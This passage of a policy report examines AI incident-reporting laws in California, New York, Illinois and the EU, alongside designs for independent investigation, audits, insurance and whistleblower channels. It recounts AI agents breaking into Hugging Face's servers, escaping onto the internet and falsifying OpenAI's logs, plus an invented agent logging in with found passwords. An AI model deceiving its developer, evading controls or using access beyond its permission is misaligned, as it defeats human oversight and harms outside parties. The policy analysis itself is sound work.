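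The fourth type requires no injury and provides the best argument that OpenAI had to report the attack. It applies only if the model deceived its developer, so the misleading label on the code an agent submitted to Hugging Face would not count. The falsified log entries might, because the logs were OpenAI's. OpenAI could reply that the known examples were small trials, and that the agents were trying to defeat a nonexistent check on their logs. But the logs did exist, and investigators later had to rely on them. The agents' escape onto the internet defeated a real control, but exploiting a software flaw isn't necessarily deception.

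Whether the exception for tests applies depends on what "this behavior" means. OpenAI had told the agents to hack, so the exception applies if the phrase covers any attempt to get past security. The phrase more naturally refers to deceiving the developer, which the test was not designed to elicit.

The last condition is that the behaviour "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", but the act doesn't define the baseline for that increase. About 700 agents jointly attacking an outside company must have seemed riskier than anything OpenAI expected from the test. The act also covers risks from models that a company uses only internally, which weakens the argument OpenAI could make that a prototype it never meant to release adds little risk to the public.

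A company could therefore honestly decide either way. In *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Fischer and Presta (2026) concluded that no AI breakout so far had clearly met the states' definition. In his lawsuit over the attack, California's attorney general seeks up to $2,500 per violation rather than SB 53's $1 million, which suggests he is relying mainly on other laws.

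### The developer decides first

Under all these laws, the developer is the first to decide whether an incident is reportable. A company that decides against reporting sends the state nothing, and none of the American acts requires it to record its reasons. The regulator therefore cannot tell an honest judgement from a deliberate misclassification. The invented laboratory would not need to relabel its six log-ins as a "test environment fault", because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion.

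The public can't check either, because incident reports are exempt from public records laws in all three states. A California resident cannot use those laws to find out whether OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack. The states will publish only anonymous, aggregated summaries. The first is due on 1 January 2027 in California, on 1 January 2028 in New York and by 1 January 2029 in Illinois.

New York officials could narrow the gap without a new law, because the state's Department of Financial Services may consider additional reporting requirements. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates by January 2027 to the definitions that determine which models and companies SB 53 covers, but its task does not include changing which incidents count.

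A large developer can also add to its own legal duties, because all three states penalise it for breaking its published safety framework. If the developer promises in the framework to report every intrusion into an outside system, it has to do so. Its lawyers therefore have a reason to keep such promises modest.

### The attack under European law

It is unclear whether the AI Act applied to the attack. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, though not testing in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that some experts think the Act did not apply for this reason. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the rules don't apply during testing, but said they do once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as he thought had happened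 with Hugging Face. The case for exempting OpenAI is also weaker because GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already released, powered about 5% of the agents in the attack.

The Act defines a "serious incident" as a failure of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm.

| Harm in the EU definition | Facts of the Hugging Face attack | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| Death or serious harm to a person's health | None known | No |
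| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Hugging Face is not obviously critical infrastructure, and no irreversible disruption is known | No |
| Infringement of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights | Depends on whether the agents obtained personal data and whether this broke data protection law | Uncertain |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | Agents broke into servers, but the harm may not have been "serious" | Disputed |

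Fischer and Presta thought the definition arguably excluded the attack. They added that the Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but isn't binding. Under that guidance, OpenAI would have had to report the attack, but a court could hold that breaking into servers without lasting damage is not serious harm to property.

OpenAI has also signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that the Code's signatories recognise that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This makes it less risky to report a doubtful case. The Code also expects developers to reassess their safety measures after near misses, which the Act does not mention, but doesn't require them to report near misses to the AI Office.

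### OpenAI's notices to the Commission

On 31 July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents before making them public (Reuters, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, 2026). OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, a day after discovering it, so the Commission must have heard within about a day of the discovery.

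On 7 September, a Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had filed a separate incident report on DseWiki but declined to say when it had arrived (ABC Color, *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*, 2026). Without that date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported before or after the story broke on 4 September. Hennis doubted that the incident met the legal definition. If he is right, OpenAI reported more than it had to, although by then it had an obvious interest in appearing open.

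In October, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. It had found their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Hardwareluxx's summary of Euronews' reporting. This doesn't imply that the companies disclosed anything false.

According to the latest reports, the inquiry had not become a formal case. Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November that the AI Office had "opened an investigation", but a Commission spokesperson said it had only requested information and was assessing the replies. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* includes that statement and relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could begin in December or be delayed until January. The Commission had also asked whether the attacks affected organisations based in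 the EU, which would help determine whether the Act applies.

The Commission may be limited in what it can punish, because its power to enforce these rules began on 2 August, after the attack on Hugging Face and most of the known activity on DseWiki. It would have a stronger case if it found that a company had answered its later questions badly. The Commission is also under political pressure. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and a formal case could worsen the dispute.

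### Employees who report and companies that lie

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that her report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and inform their directors about reports every quarter.

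Illinois copied most of these protections, but not the rule about what the company must prove. The RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers, although other employment laws may protect them.

SB 53 would probably do little to protect the engineer in the invented case. Her job may not involve catastrophic risks, and since the six log-ins are not a critical safety incident, the laboratory does not violate the act by keeping quiet about them. The act's narrow definition of such incidents therefore limits what employees can safely reveal as well as what companies must report. California's general whistleblower law might still protect her if she reasonably believed that the laboratory had broken another law, such as one on data breaches.

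In Europe, the AI Office runs an anonymous channel for people who work with developers. They can answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without giving their names, according to Help Net Security. This could prevent a repeat of the TEPCO case, in which officials gave the company its accuser's name. The AI Office's public complaints tool doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model developers, so a company that suspects an AI agent of entering its servers can't use it to complain that the developer failed to report the intrusion. In the three American states, any member of the public may report a critical safety incident.

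All three states also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. Large developers also may not mislead people about their compliance with their own frameworks. The ban covers statements to the public and to officials, but not good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time. It would probably not cover the invented laboratory's false claim that no customer data left the server, because a stolen table of addresses has little to do with catastrophic risk.

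The European rule covers developers' answers to the Commission's questions rather than a type of risk. According to Mondaq, a developer can be fined for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request. "Incomplete" matters most here because it could cover an answer that is true but leaves out the important facts, as Cruise's crash reports did.

### Federal law and reports between governments

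Fischer and Presta found that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts, and the proposed FRONTIER Act had not changed this by the end of November 2026. In their example, Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Google told the public nearly two months later, and only because *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

Other federal laws help only partly. To convict someone under the main computer crime statute, prosecutors have to prove that the person intentionally accessed a computer without permission, which is difficult when an AI agent acted on its own. Federal law also punishes false records meant to obstruct a federal investigation, as it did in Cruise's case, even if the investigation has not yet begun. But this ban doesn't require companies to report incidents.

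The state laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. The contract exception could keep some incidents in military or intelligence work out of California's reports.

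In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, committing to four layers of controls and audits. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. An audit could still uncover an unreported incident if the auditor can see the logs and is free to report what it finds.

The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents the same month. It could help during an emergency, when each government needs to know quickly whether an attack was deliberate. But a government can pass on only what it knows, and the US government would often depend on companies that no federal law clearly requires to report. The receiving government would also need some way to check the message. Without a right to ask for verification, it would learn through the channel only what the other government chose to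 send. WHO has such a right, yet it still had to wait for China's answer about Wuhan.

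## Designs for independent investigation, audit and protected reporting

None of the state AI laws provides for sending an investigator to a developer's offices after an incident. American aviation has had such investigators since 1967, when Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), and critics of the METR and Redwood inquiry wanted something similar for AI. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation as OpenAI had limited that inquiry (Fortune, 2026).

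### How the NTSB investigates

The president nominates the five members of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms (NTSB, 2024). Congress funds the board, and its investigators can subpoena records and witnesses. Staff draft the report, the members vote on the probable cause, and the board publishes the final report. Airlines and manufacturers have no right to redact it.

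The US National Transportation Safety Board was originally part of the Department of Transportation, which also contains the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Congress separated the board from the department in 1975 because an investigator may have to criticise the department it belongs to. When an Army helicopter and an airliner collided over Washington in January 2025, for example, the findings could harm both the Army and the FAA's controllers.

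The board handles about 1,200 aviation cases a year, according to NTSB's *The Investigative Process*. It can't employ an expert on every engine and cockpit, so it borrows experts from the organisations involved, which it calls parties. Under the rule reproduced by FindLaw, a party must have had staff, activities or products involved in the accident and must supply qualified technical people. Only the FAA has a right to take part. NTSB's *The Party System* explains that the parties' experts report to the NTSB and check its factual reports for accuracy. They may help only with fact-finding, and the NTSB excludes lawyers and anyone who represents claimants or insurers. Under the same rules, an AI board could let the invented laboratory send an engineer to explain its logs, but not the lawyer who cut the sentence about the network block.

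A manufacturer's engineers know its parts best, but they also have the most reason to blame the pilot. RAND's *Safety in the Skies* recommended strengthening the party process, through which manufacturers take part in National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigations. The NTSB can expel a party. In 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in California because the company had published details of the case without approval, though Tesla said it had chosen to leave. The NTSB lost Tesla's cooperation but could still demand its data. METR and Redwood could not have demanded OpenAI's data if the company had withdrawn.

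U.S. federal law also bars the use of any part of the board's reports in a civil action for damages arising from the accident. This protects the explanation of the cause, because an engineer can help the board work out why a part failed, knowing that plaintiffs cannot use the report in a suit for damages.

Victims can still sue, because the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) distinguishes the NTSB's own report, which includes its finding of cause, from the investigators' factual reports. The law firm CSH Law advises that courts admit at most the factual portions. These can be hard to separate from the rest. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a case in which a court struck out an NTSB report despite the argument that factual information from an investigation is admissible.

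The US National Transportation Safety Board cannot fine anyone or order a repair, so regulators can ignore its recommendations. Its independence also has limits. In May 2025 the White House removed the board's vice chairman, Alvin Brown, before his term ended. Members who expect the same treatment have a reason to be cautious when investigating an accident that embarrasses the president.

Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, want a federal body that could compel documents and testimony after serious AI incidents and work with outside specialists such as METR. They noted that no existing agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

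It would be difficult to find enough specialists with no ties to AI developers. Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) reported that one of the lead outside investigators of that attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR. A government board would have to recruit from the same small field, so it would need rules on conflicts of interest as well as subpoena power.

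### METR's proposal

METR published its own proposal on 28 July 2026, a day before it settled the questions for its inquiry at OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, AI companies would log every incident in which an agent acted against its users' or developers' intentions. They would investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. METR had documented 44 such incidents in a May 2026 report.

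The investigators would first establish what the agents did and which safeguards were on. Then they would look for the cause in the models' training and judge whether the developer's planned remedy would address it.

Besides reading transcripts, independent investigators would need to run the models themselves, recreate the incident, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also ask for an ablation, in which the developer removes part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes.

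Suppose the invented laboratory had trained its agent on tasks that rewarded it for using any password it found. It could train a copy without those tasks and repeat the 400 runs. A fall from 6 log-ins to none would be fairly good evidence that the tasks contributed to the log-ins, because if they made no difference, all six would occur in the first set of runs by chance less than 2% of the time. A fall from 6 to 3 would prove little. Retraining a large model is expensive, so a developer may refuse for reasons other than secrecy.

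METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower initial inquiries to establish basic facts sooner. Its main difficulty is access, because a developer can deactivate the model involved, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack. Funding is less of a problem, since METR says it takes no money from frontier developers and raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

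*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that reports based on public data leave out sensitive evidence such as an agent's reasoning. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, therefore recommends that legislators specify what data developers must preserve and require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It adds that California officials said the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's reporting threshold, so a requirement to investigate incidents above that threshold would not have covered it.

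Even a compulsory investigation starts only after someone recognises an incident as serious. It would not help if the laboratory had recorded the log-ins as a network fault and nobody outside had noticed.

### Four levels of audit

Auditors can look for unreported incidents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much a reader can rely on an auditor's conclusion. Its cost estimates are very uncertain.

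| Level | Length and estimated cost | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | One AI system, some internal documents and key staff | Any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of logs, decision records, past incidents and staff from several departments | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud |
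| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system or decision, including internal messages about safety | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware tests and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has anticipated |

At the invented laboratory, an AAL-1 auditor would test the agent and largely accept what managers said about its history, so the six log-ins would probably stay hidden. An AAL-2 auditor could sample the test logs. A random sample of 40 of the 400 runs would have about a 47% chance of including at least one of the six, but the auditor would recognise it only if the logs covered network traffic. At AAL-3, the auditor could read the chat channel in which the engineer first mentioned the connections. AAL-4 is for a laboratory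 that might forge the logs or run a second, undeclared system.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At both levels, the auditor assumes the company is not actively deceiving anyone. The audits most likely to happen soon could therefore catch carelessness and selective use of results but would be poor at detecting lies. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if investment began soon.

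They also recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without good reason. This would restore some of the pressure to disclose in Grossman's apple model, because silence would count against the company. They insist on audit funding from someone other than the company only at AAL-3. At lower levels, they would rely on disclosed terms and limits on financial ties while researchers look for better ways to pay for audits. They also want a body with government-approved standards to inspect the auditors.

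Several of the paper's contributors worked for organisations, including METR and Transluce, that assess AI systems and could gain work if developers adopted the scheme. That is a reason to examine the recommendations closely, but it does not explain the paper's acknowledgement of how little an AAL-1 audit can find.

Developers have already begun to bring in outside "embedded evaluators" who work inside the company. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. The article also reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued against significant commercial ties of this kind. Anthropic says standards for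 access, reporting and funding are still unsettled, and it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would fund their own work.

### Licensed verifiers or insurers

Some policymakers want governments to license private organisations to check AI developers. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the usual proposal, in which the state sets the safety outcomes it wants and licensed organisations compete to certify developers against them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls this idea "regulatory markets".

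Supporters of private verification argue that legislators understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. They say private verifiers are closer to the technology and can revise their standards quickly. Connecticut has passed a law creating a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully shield it from liability. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers. In July, Reuters (2026) also described a House bill under which auditors accredited by the Commerce Department would conduct security audits.

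The objection is that the developer would typically choose and pay its verifier, as the factories in Gujarat did before the trial. A verifier that insists on reclassifying a "test environment fault" may lose the client to a more lenient competitor. Supporters can reply that a lenient verifier risks its licence and reputation. But someone would first have to discover the leniency, which could take years for a rare and serious failure. The state could reduce the risk of leniency by assigning verifiers itself and checking a sample of their work, but it would then need some of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary.

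AI Frontiers prefers mandatory liability insurance. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a developer's risk, so it has a reason to inspect carefully. It can make access to incident records a condition of cover and charge more when the records look poor. It may also refuse a later claim if the developer hid an incident from it.

But an insurer cares only about losses it might have to pay for. Suppose a policy pays at most $500 million and a catastrophe would cost $20 billion. If a $1 million audit reduces the yearly chance of that catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, it saves the insurer $500,000 on average, so the insurer would not buy it. The average saving to society would be $20 million. American nuclear law narrows a similar gap by making reactor owners contribute to a common fund after a large accident.

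Insurers also need data to set a price, and most AI developers have not published how many runs their incidents came from. Brundage and colleagues mention that insurers have asked governments about excluding AI risks, so insurance might become mandatory before anyone wants to sell it. Insurance may also improve what a developer records and tells its insurer without improving what it tells the public, because once an incident has happened, the insurer saves money if the victims never learn enough to sue.

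### Confidential reports to NASA

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The next year, the FAA set up a programme to collect reports of such near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began to receive the reports instead. The FAA funds the programme, which is called the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

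A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a report with a name and telephone number. Analysts may call with questions. They then remove everything that identifies the reporter and send back the slip with the reporter's name. NASA warns the FAA or the industry about urgent hazards and puts anonymized reports in a public database.

The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone, except for reports of accidents or crimes, which NASA passes on with the names attached. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still record it, but it will waive the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The reporter must also have filed within ten days and have no violation on record from the previous five years.

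NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) mainly protects the first stage of reporting, when a person decides whether to tell anyone. It is much weaker at later stages, because NASA cannot compel evidence or ask follow-up questions of a reporter whose name it has discarded. A pilot who files to avoid a suspension may also leave out the worst part of what happened. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports doesn't measure how often incidents happen.

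An AI version would also have trouble keeping reporters anonymous. A report of a misread chart could have come from any of thousands of pilots, but an account of 1,200 agents in a hacking test would immediately identify the company, and perhaps the team. The agency receiving such reports might have to combine several before publishing, which would delay the warning.

### Employees and logs that managers do not control

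An employee channel serves a different purpose from ASRS, because the employee may be reporting a manager's misconduct rather than her own mistake. It must lead to someone the manager cannot instruct, such as a regulator or an outside ombudsman. A committee of the company's directors is less independent, but it can demand documents immediately. The engineer in the invented case could send any of them her original draft, which would show what the laboratory knew before the communications team rewrote it. This channel therefore protects drafting and sign-off better than most others.

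Whoever receives a tip must be able to act on it, so an ombudsman who can only forward it to the legal department adds little. Anonymous informants are easy to identify if only three people saw the log they cite. Brundage and colleagues suggest whistleblower bounties as part of their highest level of assurance, and the Securities and Exchange Commission already pays informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. A large reward can compensate for a lost career, but it can also attract weak claims that cost money to sort through.

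Logs can preserve evidence even when no employee comes forward. In a tamper-evident log, a computer calculates a short code from each entry and the code of the entry before it, so changing an entry changes its code and every later one. The company sends the latest code to an outsider every hour. The outsider doesn't need to see the entries, but can later detect that someone changed or deleted one.

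The method cannot show that an entry was true when the computer wrote it, so it would have preserved the false entries that some agents made in the Hugging Face attack. Even a perfect archive cannot protect detection, but testing the monitoring system by attacking it can. On 6 October, METR argued that tools for observing AI systems should have the same protection as other critical security infrastructure. That month it also reported that two outsiders, one from METR and one from Redwood, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new weaknesses.

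The company must also keep the right log entries for long enough. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months but does not specify fields for an agent's tool use or changes to its memory. Six months may be too short, since OpenAI took about seven months to notice one of the file uploads it disclosed in September 2026. But keeping everything indefinitely also has risks, because Pustozerova and colleagues warn that attackers may target reporting systems and that detailed reports can leak private data.

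| Design | Who appoints the checkers | Who pays | What they can compel | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | The president and the Senate | Taxpayers | Records and testimony | The board |
| METR's proposal | The developer, unless a law requires otherwise | Donors, in METR's case | Nothing | The investigators, on terms agreed with the developer |
| AAL-2 audit | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | What the contract allows | The auditor or the developer, often in summary |
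| Licensed verifier | The developer, from a government list | The developer | What the licence and contract allow | Depends on the law |
| Liability insurance | The insurer | The developer, through premiums | Whatever the insurer makes a condition of cover | Usually nobody |
| ASRS | NASA | The FAA | Nothing | NASA, without names |
| Employee channel | The regulator or the company's directors | Whoever runs the channel | Depends on the recipient | The recipient, if anyone |
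| Outside copy of log codes | The regulator or the developer | The developer | Nothing, though it exposes changes | Nobody, until an inquiry |

### Leniency or exposure

Designers of reporting systems disagree about whether confidentiality makes reporting more honest. Some argue that people will not volunteer their mistakes to someone who will publish the reports or punish them. GovAI's brief recommends trying safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports.

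Denmark provides some of the best evidence for this view. In 2001, it gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and freedom from punishment if they reported an incident within 72 hours, except for accidents, sabotage and negligence caused by drugs or alcohol. Reports rose from about 15 in the previous year to 980 in the first year. Reports of aircraft coming too close together rose from no more than 15 to between 40 and 50. Such incidents are unlikely to have tripled in a year, so most of that rise was probably better reporting. But the same law made it an offence not to report, and the figures don't separate the effect of leniency from the effect of the threat of punishment.

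Critics of confidential reporting and penalty waivers argue that they protect the wrong people. Henry Papadatos, who runs the AI safety organisation SaferAI, told Curi that public transparency is "really important" and that relying on companies' goodwill is not enough. Publication also lets outsiders compare accounts. If Cruise's briefings to each official had been strictly confidential, the dragging could have stayed hidden for longer. Waiving penalties can also weaken deterrence, particularly if a company can claim the waiver after learning that a journalist is about to publish.

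The two sides would disagree much less if they specified who is reporting. A pilot who misreads a chart gains nothing from the error and might die if it happens again, whereas a company may profit from a launch while a hidden fault harms somebody else. Promising confidentiality to the pilot but not to the company is therefore reasonable. The type of event also matters. A near miss leaves no victim who needs to know, but if an agent has entered a server, the owner needs to be told in time to change the passwords that day.

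A confidential report from an employee may reveal that the company has concealed serious harm. If the agency acts on the report, managers may guess who wrote it and other employees may stop reporting, but if the agency keeps the report secret, it helps to conceal the harm. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) deals with this by telling people in advance that it will pass on reports of accidents and crimes. Some people will then stay silent about the worst events, so investigators need other ways to find out about those events.

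### Dividing the work between two channels

Wei and Heim examine incident reporting in nine safety-critical cases and discuss both thresholds for mandatory reporting and voluntary channels. A system with both can offer leniency for voluntary reports while keeping penalties in the mandatory channel.

| | Mandatory channel | Voluntary channel |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The company, by name | Any individual, in confidence |
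| What belongs there | Harm, or entry into someone else's system | Near misses, doubts about safeguards and suspected concealment |
| Deadline | Days, with corrections later | Short enough to earn protection |
| Penalty | For silence, delay or falsehood | None for an honest mistake reported in time |
| What the public sees | The company's name, the facts and the number of runs | Patterns and warnings, without names |

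If the invented laboratory's agent found a stranger's password but didn't use it, the engineer could report that near miss confidentially. The laboratory would have to report the six log-ins, the 400 runs and the copied table through the mandatory channel, and also tell the other company. Reporting before anyone asked could lower its fine, but it would still owe compensation.

Companies should not be able to meet their legal duty to report by using the voluntary channel, or their lawyers would send serious incidents there. Confidentiality should not cover the underlying facts, so a court could keep the engineer's report private and still order the laboratory to produce the network log.

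The agency can also compare reports from the two channels. If employees describe intrusions at five developers in a year and only two of those developers have reported any, the agency can send auditors to the other three. The auditors can examine the logs without revealing that an employee prompted the visit, especially if the agency also makes random visits to developers nobody has complained about.

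### When a government investigates itself

Both channels lead to a government, which may have caused the incident or want it kept quiet. A separate board offers some protection, and other bodies check the board. The U.S. Code (2011), for example, provides for evaluations and audits of the NTSB. But the NTSB does not normally investigate purely military accidents, and no similar body examines failures of intelligence.

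Inspectors general do much of the independent investigation of government departments. They sit inside a department but report to Congress as well as to its head, and they can demand the department's records. The Defense Department inspector general's review of Pat Tillman's death shows how useful this access is. But their tenure is insecure. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, including the Defense Department's. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress the required notice and reasons, but did not reinstate them.

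Legislatures can summon officials whom the executive would rather protect and ask why an inquiry was narrow. According to TechSpot, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked OpenAI in September 2026 about its restrictions on independent investigators. But the party that controls a committee usually decides whether it issues subpoenas, so scrutiny may weaken when that party also runs the government. Committees also depend on the records they receive, and such records misled senators about the Gulf of Tonkin and Cambodia.

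Courts can order an agency to produce evidence, but they often defer to claims of secrecy. In 1948 an Air Force B-29 carrying secret equipment crashed in Georgia, and the widows of three civilian engineers sued. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court accepted the claim of secrecy without reading the report. Decades later, one victim's daughter found the declassified text, which described missing heat shields and said little about the secret equipment. The families accused the government of deceiving the court. An appeals court refused to reopen the case in 2005, reasoning that even ordinary details of the aircraft could have been sensitive at the time. A judge could have tested the claim in 1953 by reading the report privately.

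Reporters can choose their own questions and publish without an official's consent, but they cannot compel anyone to answer. They exposed the Kabul strike quickly because cameras, relatives and neighbours in the city provided evidence that the military did not control, but they had to sue to get the military's own assessments.
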